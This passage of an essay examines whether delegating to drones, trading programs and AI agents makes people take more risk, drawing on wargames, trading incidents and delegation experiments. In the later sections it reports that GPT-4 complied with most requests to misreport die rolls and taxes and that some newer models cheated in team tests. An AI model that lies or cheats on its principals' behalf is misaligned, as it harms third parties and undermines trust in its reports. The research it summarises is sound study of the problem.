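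When Lin-Greenberg asked 303 members of the public the same yes-or-no question, the type of force made no significant difference. Support was 61 percent for ground troops, 52 percent for a bomber and 57 percent for a drone. In the survey of 1,609 people, by contrast, the type of force mattered a good deal. The public's answers were also a poor guide to the officers'. Lin-Greenberg suggests that members of the public are never asked to launch missions and may not have thought through the risks.

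He also ran a wargame, an exercise in which players plan a response to an invented crisis. Seven teams of national security professionals had to photograph a suspected training camp near a disputed border, using an unarmed crewed plane, an unarmed drone or both. Six teams chose the drone alone, and the seventh sent both together. One player joked that there would be no family to write to if the drone was shot down, and another suggested using it as "bait to test adversary reactions".

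The players still took some care with the drone. Four teams thought the enemy would be more likely to fire at an aircraft with nobody in it. One team planned to fly it higher and further from the border, even though the pictures would be worse. Although no crew was at risk, the players could still lose the aircraft and its secret technology.

Another team liked the drone partly because the United States could deny having sent it. This reason is more worrying, because deniability makes the country responsible less likely to have to answer for a crash without making the crash any less harmful. Removing the crew does reduce the harm, which is a good reason to take more risk.

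Real governments may behave in a similar way. Lin-Greenberg notes that Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could spy on Pakistan but rarely violated its airspace. Iran built up a fleet of drones during the 2010s, and in 2017 several of them crossed the border. Pakistan shot one down that June. Lin-Greenberg says only that the drones "may have enabled" these flights. That caution seems right, because relations between the two countries could have changed for other reasons.

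### Reacting to a loss

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied how people respond after a risky mission fails, which is a different decision from whether to start one. The 28 participants were split into seven teams, and each team played a separate game. In every game, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a friendly neighbour. Four teams lost a drone, and the other three lost a plane and its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

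All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were all in the crewed group. That is good evidence for such a small experiment, though seven teams are too few to reliably estimate the size of the effect.

The teams' discussions differed as much as their plans. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed, referring to a type of drone. In a game where the crew had died, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." In a separate survey of 158 officers, respondents also favoured a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

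Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Overall, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make military confrontations more frequent but less likely to grow into wars. A government using drones might start more missions and lose more aircraft but cause less harm after each loss, so the total harm could rise or fall.

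The online shop can't count on the same trade-off. Restraint helps after a drone is lost because an angry response could kill people and provoke another attack. If an agent deletes the shop's customer records, the manager's reaction doesn't change what the customers have lost. A calm reaction may well be worse, because the manager might then leave the agent's access unchanged.

The wargames contain a hint of this. After losing its drone, one team moved later flights further from the border. A different team planned another reconnaissance flight to show resolve. Both were reasonable responses to Katunia, but only the first made another loss less likely.

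Muted reactions to drone losses can also make those losses more common. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect no retaliation. An operator that estimates drone losses from its crewed fleet's record could therefore underestimate them.

### What the Reaper losses can tell us

The United States has recently lost many MQ-9 Reapers, large drones used for surveillance and airstrikes. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that at least 45 were lost in that war, about a quarter of the fleet. More than 20 others were lost over Yemen in 2024 and 2025. TechRadar's *Forty-five Reapers lost as Iran's defenses expose a costly weakness* values the 45 at $1.3 billion, or about $29 million each.

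Researchers for the US Congress had counted 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the Iran war by 5 October 2026, according to *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (Scanlon, 2026). More than half of them, 45, were Reapers, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026).

These numbers can't show whether commanders fly drones more boldly. The Air Force historian Daniel Haulman summed up that idea as "More willing to lose is more willing to use," a line quoted in a 2016 commentary on drones in the magazine Providence. To test it, we would also need to know how many hours each type of aircraft flew and how dangerous its missions were. The list also mixes aircraft destroyed in flight with others damaged on the ground, including jets hit in an Iranian strike on a base in Jordan. And Reapers are easy targets for a country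 with air defences, however cautiously their pilots fly.

Even if commanders did send Reapers where they would never have sent a crew, that would be a sensible use of a replaceable machine, provided the missions were worth flying. The 45 losses would then count in the Reaper's favour, because no crew was on board.

The Pentagon also pays for every Reaper. According to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026), Pentagon officials are increasingly worried that the campaign is using up drones and missiles faster than industry can replace them. An operator in that position has a strong reason to become more careful, even if it cares about nobody else. None of these figures includes losses among people on the ground, which any case for moral hazard would have to include.

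Peacetime accident rates would exclude the effects of enemy action, but they would still reflect both the pilot's behaviour and the aircraft's design. Walsh and Schulzke note that drones can suffer faults in their control systems. A buyer may also reasonably pay for fewer backup systems in an aircraft that carries nobody. Either could raise the crash rate without any pilot taking more risk. A better study would have the same pilots fly the same routes from a cockpit and from a ground station, and record how close they came to bad weather, the ground and other aircraft.

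### Drivers who thought their robot was fragile

A laboratory experiment with a small wheeled robot offers slightly more direct evidence about the operator. In Rea and Young's *It's not what you think* (2023), volunteers steered the robot through an obstacle course from another room, watching through its camera. They drove the same robot each time but believed they were testing three different ones.

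In one version, an information sheet described each robot's toughness, balance, motor power and traction. One robot sounded safe and sturdy, another risky, and the third in between. If people drive less carefully when they think a collision will do no harm, the sturdy robot should have hit more things.

The 21 drivers whose results counted averaged 5.8 collisions when driving the robot described as "safe" and 6.0 when driving the one described as "unsafe", a difference that was not significant. The descriptions did change what people believed about the robot's speed, weight and safety, even after they had driven it. Their beliefs about its toughness, which matter most here, shifted only slightly and not significantly.

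In another version, only the stiffness of the joystick changed, but the researchers told the 22 drivers that it reflected the robot's physical design. The drivers thought the robot with the stiff joystick was safer, and they also crashed it less, averaging 6.6 collisions, compared with 11.4 for the loosest joystick, which is the opposite of risk compensation. When Rea and Young told 18 new drivers that only the joystick had changed, collisions instead rose slightly with stiffness, from 6.3 to 8.2. With the loosest joystick, the first group had crashed nearly twice as often as the second, and Rea and Young suggest that the story about different robots may have taken up some of the drivers' attention.

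The experiment is weak evidence about moral hazard in any case, because it changed only what drivers believed. Nobody had to pay for a broken robot, however the robot was described.

Rea and Young did, however, leave out two people from the joystick study who made no attempt to avoid obstacles. They gave the example of a driver laughing and pushing things around, apparently on purpose. Leaving these two out makes sense in a study of how design affects ordinary driving, but they are especially relevant to the question of how people treat a robot when they have nothing to lose.

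### Harm to people on the ground

Most of the evidence so far concerns how much risk people will take with a machine. With drones, any added risk can fall on other people or on the machine alone.

Ord gives an example in which taking more risk with an aircraft can protect civilians. Bomber crews often fly high to avoid enemy fire, which makes it harder to see and hit the right target. A drone pilot can fly closer, because losing the aircraft would not kill a crew. The drone is then more likely to be shot down, but the people below may be safer. A rule that told commanders to treat drones as carefully as crewed aircraft could get more civilians killed.

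The answer changes if the drone replaces soldiers on the ground, who may be better placed to check whether they have found the right person. It also changes if nobody would have attacked without a drone, because every civilian death in the strike is then an additional one. Providence's commentary suggests this happened under President Obama, who used armed drones in Libya, Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan in ways that he "arguably would not" have used crewed aircraft. That judgement can't be checked directly, because it is about what he would have done without drones.

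Figures on civilian deaths don't settle the matter either. Ord cites one compilation for Pakistan from 2004 to 2010, in which drones killed 17 intended targets for every civilian, compared with 4 for Pakistan's special forces and 3 for its army. But two other counts he cites, which run to 2014, imply between 3 and 10 other deaths for each civilian killed by a drone. At the low end of that range, drones did no better than the army. Even the best ratio wouldn't show how many of the strikes would have happened without drones.

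The public does seem to care about civilian deaths. In further experiments, Walsh and Schulzke found that people supported an attack less if it put civilians in unnecessary danger, even when the target was a group that directly threatened the United States. People led to expect few civilian deaths also felt more regret when a strike killed some, though this effect was weaker when a precision weapon came from a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore raise the standard people expect a government to meet, which would work against moral hazard. But this can only happen if the public finds out who died, which is harder when a government can deny having sent the drone.

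The example of the low-flying drone suggests that someone approving an AI agent's access could usefully ask who is safer because the machine is taking the risk. The online shop's customers are safer, but only if the agent makes its mistakes on a copy of their records.

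## What automated trading showed

The drones in those studies still had pilots, but financial firms let software place orders by itself, often faster than anyone could check them. Automated trading is therefore a closer match for AI agents. The match is imperfect because the programs in the cases below followed fixed rules, while an AI agent works out many of its own steps.

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares in one company. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund uses a program that splits the order into small pieces and sells them over several hours. The fund gives the program the goal of selling all the shares, and should also set limits, such as the lowest price it may accept, the largest order it may place and how quickly it may sell. The program also needs access to the exchange, which in the United States is usually through a broker, because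 only brokers can be members of a stock exchange.

The goal, limits and route make up the program's permission scope. If the fund forgets to set a minimum price, the program may sell at a price that nobody at the fund would have accepted.

### Brokers that didn't check their customers' orders

An exchange identifies a broker's orders by a code, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code. By 2009, some US brokers were letting customers' programs use their codes with no checks, a practice traders called "naked" access. These orders went straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's computers, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned the practice.

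Customers liked naked access because it was fast and cheap and kept their strategies private. Brokers gained business and could qualify for the discounts exchanges give to members who trade a lot. One estimate put naked access at 38 percent of daily US share trading, while a brokerage that wrote to the SEC gave a range of 10 to 38 percent. Some brokers accepted their customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. A broker without checks of its own might not know what a customer was trading.

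In a hypothetical example from the SEC, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The broker would be responsible for those trades if the customer couldn't pay. Brokers sometimes lost money this way. In its January 2010 proposal for the rule, the SEC cited Southwest Securities, which reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker trading through it went far over its credit limits. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close.

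But a broker can't pay more than it owns, which is the problem Shavell described. If a customer's program bankrupted the broker, firms on the other side of its trades could lose money too. Wild price swings can also harm other investors immediately. In September 2008, one firm's mistaken orders briefly drove Google's share price down by as much as 93 percent, and Nasdaq had to cancel many trades.

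Of these trading cases, naked access is the clearest example of brokers collecting fees for access while other firms and investors shared the risk. The SEC knew of brokers that refused to offer it because of the risks, and warned that competition could force them to offer it anyway. Overconfidence couldn't explain a decision to give in to that pressure, because the broker would already know the risks.

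That is moral hazard, but the SEC was predicting how these brokers might behave and had not measured it. Brokers that already offered naked access may have trusted their customers' programs, which would be closer to risk compensation. The comparison is also between checked and unchecked orders, not between software and staff. People make enormous trading mistakes too. In December 2005, a trader at the Japanese firm Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each.

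### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC's answer was Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. A broker must now have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order

- would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance,
- has an unreasonable price or size, or
- appears to be a duplicate.

The broker must control these financial checks itself and can no longer rely on a customer's promise. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

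Some firms objected that the checks would slow trading, make some strategies unworkable and drive small firms out. They also expected fewer people to be willing to buy and sell at any given moment, which would raise costs for everyone. The SEC accepted that some of this might happen but thought the protection was worth it. It estimated that 1,375 brokers would together spend about $114 million at first and about $113 million a year afterwards, though several firms thought that estimate was far too low.

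The prediction about trading costs was wrong. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied what happened when the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks slowed orders down, and some strategies that depended on speed disappeared, but trading became cheaper for everyone who bought or sold at the prices on offer.

If a trader has offered to sell a share at $20 when good news arrives, a very fast program can buy it before the trader can raise the price. Traders who expect this protect themselves by offering slightly worse prices to everybody. Once the checks slowed the fastest programs, traders had more time to update their offers and could offer better prices.

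Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, produced a similar effect in a laboratory market. When they replaced one large human trader with a program that accepted out-of-date offers after news, the remaining people earned less on average, and the total gains from trading didn't change significantly. With a program that made its own offers, the market achieved 60 percent of the possible gains, compared with 35 percent when only people traded, but nearly all of the improvement went to the program.

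Naked access had therefore probably been costing other investors money even on days when nothing went wrong. That cost came from speed, so we can't use it to estimate how often unchecked programs would have caused a disaster, or how many disasters the rule has prevented.

The rule covers a customer's orders whether a person or a program produced them, so an AI agent trading shares through a US broker should face the same checks. These would block an absurdly large order but not a series of bad trades within the limits that slowly lost its owner's savings. Some brokers still fail to set reasonable order limits, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

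### The crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, six months before the SEC adopted the rule, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and then recovered. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and that the fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value.

The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. It describes how a large investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned.

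The firm set the program to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's target for the next would be about 900.

Trading was heavy that afternoon even as genuine buyers became scarce, though heavy trading often means that there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This pushed up the number of trades, so the program sold even faster and finished in about 20 minutes. The E-Mini stopped falling after the futures exchange's safeguard automatically paused trading for five seconds.

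The same firm had sold a similar amount within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

The firm's two sales allow only a rough comparison between more and less human involvement. The later sale had less and caused much more trouble, but the earlier one also relied on programs, and those had better limits. Market conditions also differed. Investors were already nervous about Europe's debts on 6 May, and Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that sellers were struggling to find buyers before the large sale began. A human trader with the same instructions might have sold just as fast, although most would probably have called someone when the price collapsed.

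The firm bore part of the loss from its mistake, because it got worse prices as it sold into a falling market. Anyone else who sold during those minutes also lost out, while buyers did well. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those shortly before. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders. Investors who had sold at a 30 percent discount did not have their trades cancelled.

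Others outside the firm lost money, but that doesn't show that the firm left out the price limit because others would bear the losses. The firm had a strong reason of its own to want a good price. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", and the firm most likely chose poor settings on a bad day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost it more than $460 million in under an hour. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back almost a decade.

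The program, called SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the feature had bought or sold, and nobody tested the feature again. From then on, the feature could not detect when an order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work. The new software reused an old switch, which turned on a new service on the seven updated servers but an abandoned feature on the eighth.

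The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight's system began sending staff automatic e-mails that named the old feature. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop when it had bought or sold enough. Senior staff quickly noticed a large and growing position in one of Knight's internal accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

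Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This made those servers run the old feature as well, and the problem got worse.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions produced the loss, about $10 million for every minute the program ran.

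Knight paid nearly all of the cost. Its trades moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5 percent, but this gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first case under the market access rule.

Knight bore its own loss, so its case is evidence of weak controls, not moral hazard. It had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Like PocketOS, it had a lot to lose but didn't see the danger in advance.

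The chief executive's required certification didn't help much either. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the firm's controls complied. The SEC found this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. A colleague checking the eighth server, or an automatic stop at the $2 million limit, would have helped much more.

Outsiders might still have paid if the program had run a little longer or prices had moved a little further against Knight, because the loss could then have been more than the firm was able to pay. The actual loss left Knight struggling to meet capital requirements for brokers, and its unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion.

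### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the wrong box. The system treated it as a number of units and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, reconstructed what happened in its *Final Notice* (2024).

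At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large UK firms, lists 65 of the warnings as "hard" blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were "soft", and the trader used the option to dismiss them all without reading them. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". People who approve an AI agent's requests can also fall into the habit of approving them without reading them.

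| Stage | Value of the order still going ahead |
| --- | --- |
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| After the trading program rejected seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled at 9:10 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, but the soft warnings stopped none of it. Most of the remaining protection came from the trading program the trader had chosen, which spreads an order over the day. It sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. Further checks suspended orders worth $163 billion during that time. The program that sold the E-Mini contracts in 2010 had no time limit, and it finished its $4 billion sale in not much more than 14 minutes.

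Citigroup's human monitors did very little to catch the mistake. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team sent an e-mail about the problem at 9:31, after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, which together exceeded the trading loss. An index of large European companies outside the UK fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, although the FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's sales. Other investors who sold during the fall probably got a poor price, to the benefit of whoever bought from them.

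The trader typed a number into the wrong box by accident, so the mistake wasn't moral hazard. Citigroup's behaviour is harder to excuse, because its New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of an order since 2013 and its London desk had none. The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls from 2018. A firm that leaves a known weakness in place may be giving too little weight to the harm it could do to others.

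It may also just be slow and badly organised. Citigroup had corrected most of the problems its internal reviews found, and it bore the trading loss itself. Whatever the reason for the delay, the fines made the firm pay for some of the danger it had created for everyone else in the market.

### Do investors take more risk when they delegate?

These investigations are good evidence about how controls fail, but they can't show whether handing a job to a program makes people take bigger risks. Several experiments with investors address that question more directly. In most of them the investors bear their own losses, so any extra risk they take can't be moral hazard. It could still come from trust in the delegate or from a feeling that someone else is responsible.

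In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024) gave almost 600 people a series of choices between gambles for real money. For some choices, they could pay 10 pence or £1 to copy the decision of an earlier participant, whom the experimenters called an "expert".

In the simplest task, one option paid out if a coin landed heads and the other paid the same amount if it landed tails. An expert couldn't help people choose, but a surprisingly large share paid for one anyway. Freer and colleagues conclude that many of them wanted someone else to blame if they lost.

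The harder tasks offered a choice between safer and riskier gambles. If delegation makes risk more acceptable, more people should delegate when they have this choice, but Freer and colleagues found no evidence that they did. More people did delegate in the most complicated task, but probably because delegating saved them effort.

This result is about why people delegate, but someone granting access to an agent has usually decided to delegate already, so how much risk they ask the delegate to take matters more. An earlier Swedish experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues, which Freer and colleagues summarise, measured this. Members of the public could hand an investment decision to a finance professional or to an algorithm. They delegated most often to the algorithm, and least often to professionals whose pay didn't depend on the result. They also asked for more risk than they thought they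 had taken when investing for themselves.

That is the most direct evidence here that delegating can make people bolder, but it has two weaknesses. People may misjudge how much risk they took themselves. The preference for the algorithm and the request for more risk are also separate findings, so they don't show that people wanted more risk because a machine would be handling their money. A later analysis of the same experiment found that asking for more risk didn't reliably produce it. The professionals' portfolios for cautious and adventurous clients overlapped considerably.

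People can also take more risk without meaning to. In an experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, investors could copy other investors with a single click, as they can on some trading websites. Many copied whoever had earned the most. Success was mostly luck, so the top earners tended to be people who had taken big risks and won, and copying them could lead to much more risk-taking. When Freer and colleagues also told people how good each expert's decisions had been, far fewer chose the high earners. A manager who picks an AI agent because of one big success could make the same mistake, and the agent's failure rate would be more informative.

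Only one of these experiments, *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), let participants use trading robots. Students traded an asset whose true value they knew, in a type of market where prices often rise far above that value and then collapse. In some sessions they could trade only by hand. In others they could also launch simple robots, which, depending on the session, they could stop at any time or not at all.

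Prices strayed from the true value as far and as often with robots as in the manual sessions, even when nobody could stop a robot. Sudden crashes and jumps were also more common in the early rounds. The researchers had expected robots to improve prices, especially when students couldn't stop them, because students would have to think carefully before launching one. At least one robot was involved in between two-thirds and four-fifths of all trades. Students who used robots and also traded by hand earned more.

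The prospect of being stuck with a bad robot didn't make the market calmer. But there were only four manual sessions, compared with 13 with robots, and Asparouhova and colleagues had predicted the early crashes without assuming recklessness, because traders need time to learn how everyone else's robots will behave. The students also had their own money at stake throughout. To test for moral hazard, the experimenters would have had to make other participants pay part of a robot's losses and then see whether its owner gave it looser limits.

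## How delegating to a machine changes the person who delegates

Economists and psychologists have run experiments in which one person delegates and somebody else bears the consequences. Most measure honesty or generosity, and very few measure risk-taking. They still show whether people will have a machine do something they wouldn't do themselves, and whether they would ask the same of a human.

### Letting a machine report the die

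In the largest project, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

In the basic task, participants watch a die roll in private and report the number. Each roll pays one US cent per spot reported, so over ten rolls an honest person earns about 35 cents and someone who always reports a six earns 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

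In one experiment with 597 people, some reported their own die rolls and the rest had to let a machine report for them. The researchers varied how the second group instructed the machine.

| How people took part | What they had to decide | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | Each number | 95% |
| Gave the machine rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
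| Chose training examples | Which of three sets of past reports the machine should learn from | About 50% |
| Set a broad goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

Someone who gave the machine rules had to state the lie openly to cheat, for example by telling it to report a six when the die showed a one. Someone using the dial only had to turn it towards profit.

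In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated about as often as the people who had no choice. The share who delegated was about the same for all three methods of instructing the machine, although Köbis and colleagues had expected it to be higher when the instructions could be vague. So people didn't seem to choose the machine to cheat, though many cheated once they had one to instruct.

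The dial may exaggerate the effect, because labelling one end "maximize profit" could make profit look like a goal the researchers approved of. The researchers got similar results with other labels, but those also presented profit as something to prioritise. Vagueness can't fully explain the effect either, because honesty fell by 20 points even when people had to spell out the rules, a drop the researchers hadn't predicted.

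Cheating is also different from taking a risk. Someone who rolls a one and reports a six is certain to gain five cents. The online shop's manager isn't lying to anyone and hopes the merge will succeed.

A broad goal lets people avoid saying what they want done, and this part of the research carries over to AI agents. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that if this earned a bit more, "I would not be too sad." The shop's manager could similarly ask an agent to have the customer list clean by Monday. Meeting that deadline might mean deleting records without checking them, but the manager never has to write that down. An employee given the same instruction could ask what the manager meant, and the manager would then have to answer.

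### Asking a person and asking a machine

Those experiments compared using a machine with doing the task yourself. An operator's usual alternative to an agent is an employee, so it is more relevant to compare a machine with a human delegate.

Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die task in their own words, both for a human delegate and for the language model GPT-4. Another 975 people acted as the human delegates and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. By their own description, the writers asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. Their requests to the human and to the machine did not differ significantly.

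The delegates' behaviour differed much more. The Max Planck Society gives these figures for requests to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human delegates who complied | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax reports | 26% | 61% |

Out of 100 people who asked a delegate for the most profitable lie about their die rolls, 42 would get it from a human and 93 from GPT-4. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of delegate the instructions meant for the other, so differences in wording didn't cause it.

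This is the best evidence so far for the earlier argument that staff restrain a manager partly by refusing. But the human delegates were strangers who risked only a small bonus. An employee whose rent depends on the manager might refuse less often. A request to lie is also easier to recognise as wrong than a plan to edit a live database with too few checks, so people may object less to recklessness than to fraud.

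The tax task is closer to a case where outsiders bear the loss. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human delegates to declare 85.0 percent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 percent. On $10 of income, the difference hides an extra 21 cents and costs the Red Cross about 7 cents. It is statistically significant but small, and people who read the instructions afterwards didn't notice it.

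Moral hazard can't explain that small difference, because a given lie costs the Red Cross the same amount whoever tells it. People may find it more embarrassing to ask another person to cheat than to ask a machine.

An operator can also get a dishonest delegate without asking for anything improper. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people how several delegates had reported past die rolls and let them pick one. People preferred dishonest delegates and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

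That finding matters more now that models differ so much. The language models in these experiments, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are all old. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven newer ones in teams where an agent could cheat. With a teammate that posted nothing, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and the other three did so about 80 percent of the time. Unlike the earlier experiments, this test had no person asking for dishonesty, so its rates aren't comparable with GPT-4's. But an operator who picks a model for its results may also be choosing how likely it is to cheat.

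Safeguards reduced obedience in the older models. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added automatically to the end of each person's instructions. A general reminder about honesty and fairness worked less well. Vendors would find the ban hard to copy because they would need to know in advance what each customer's agent might lie about.

### Handing over a selfish choice

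In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 percent of people used ChatGPT, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

Those people gave significantly less. In a control group, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps in place of ChatGPT, so the researchers could separate the effect of an AI that people might hold responsible from the effect of having any software in between. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it.

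More generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that the difference between those who used it and those who didn't arose because selfish people chose it. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel worse about keeping the money, so they gain more by sharing the responsibility. If they're right, an agent could affect even a conscientious manager. But the control group used a program, not a person, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been more generous through a human assistant.

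Hüholt and Szech (2026) did compare the two in *Trusting machines with morality*. People could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could hand the decision to a delegate. The researchers actually made one in ten of the donations.

In a study of 800 participants, mostly students, 17 percent delegated the decision when they could delegate to an AI, but only 6.75 percent did when they could delegate to another participant. In larger German and American samples, 27.8 percent delegated to an AI and 18.3 percent to another participant. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible for the decision, and the drop was larger with an AI.

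The difference in delegation is clear, but the reason for it is harder to establish. In the first study, 44 percent of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, compared with 4 percent of those who chose a human. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a more common explanation for choosing a human. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to be rid of the decision. In support, they found that people offered an AI delegate rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). People offered a human delegate rated AI the same either way.

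The result is suggestive, but the human delegate was a random stranger, and people could reasonably expect more from an AI. A manager would normally choose an employee who knew the job. The experiment also measured only whether people handed over the choice, and they couldn't tell the delegate to do something riskier or more selfish.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to have measured how much risk people choose when the only difference is whether an AI or a human carries out the risky task. The survey of military officers and the investment experiments came close, but the drones in the survey had human pilots and the investors risked their own money.

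*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) came closer in one respect, because a failure in its experiment hurt a third person. The researchers had 149 people in Germany solve ten logic puzzles, then choose whether to submit their own answers or a delegate's. One submitted answer was drawn at random, and another participant received extra money only if it was right.

Some people could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm. The researchers gave the algorithm the same error rate as the people in the room and showed everyone a chart of their potential delegate's mistakes. The task, stakes and odds were therefore nearly identical for both groups.

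Of the people offered a machine, 56.2 percent delegated to it, compared with 46.1 percent of those offered a human. The difference wasn't significant, but the sample was small. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 6 points in the human's favour to 26 in the machine's, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to an operator. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were much more likely to delegate.

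Participants could also raise or cut each other's pay based on the other person's decision and its outcome. When a machine's answer failed, they gave the delegator €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for someone whose own answer had failed. With a human delegate, the amounts were €0.83 and €0.73, which wasn't a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

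The evidence that the machine's effect differs from the human's is weaker than it looks. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily explain the gap.

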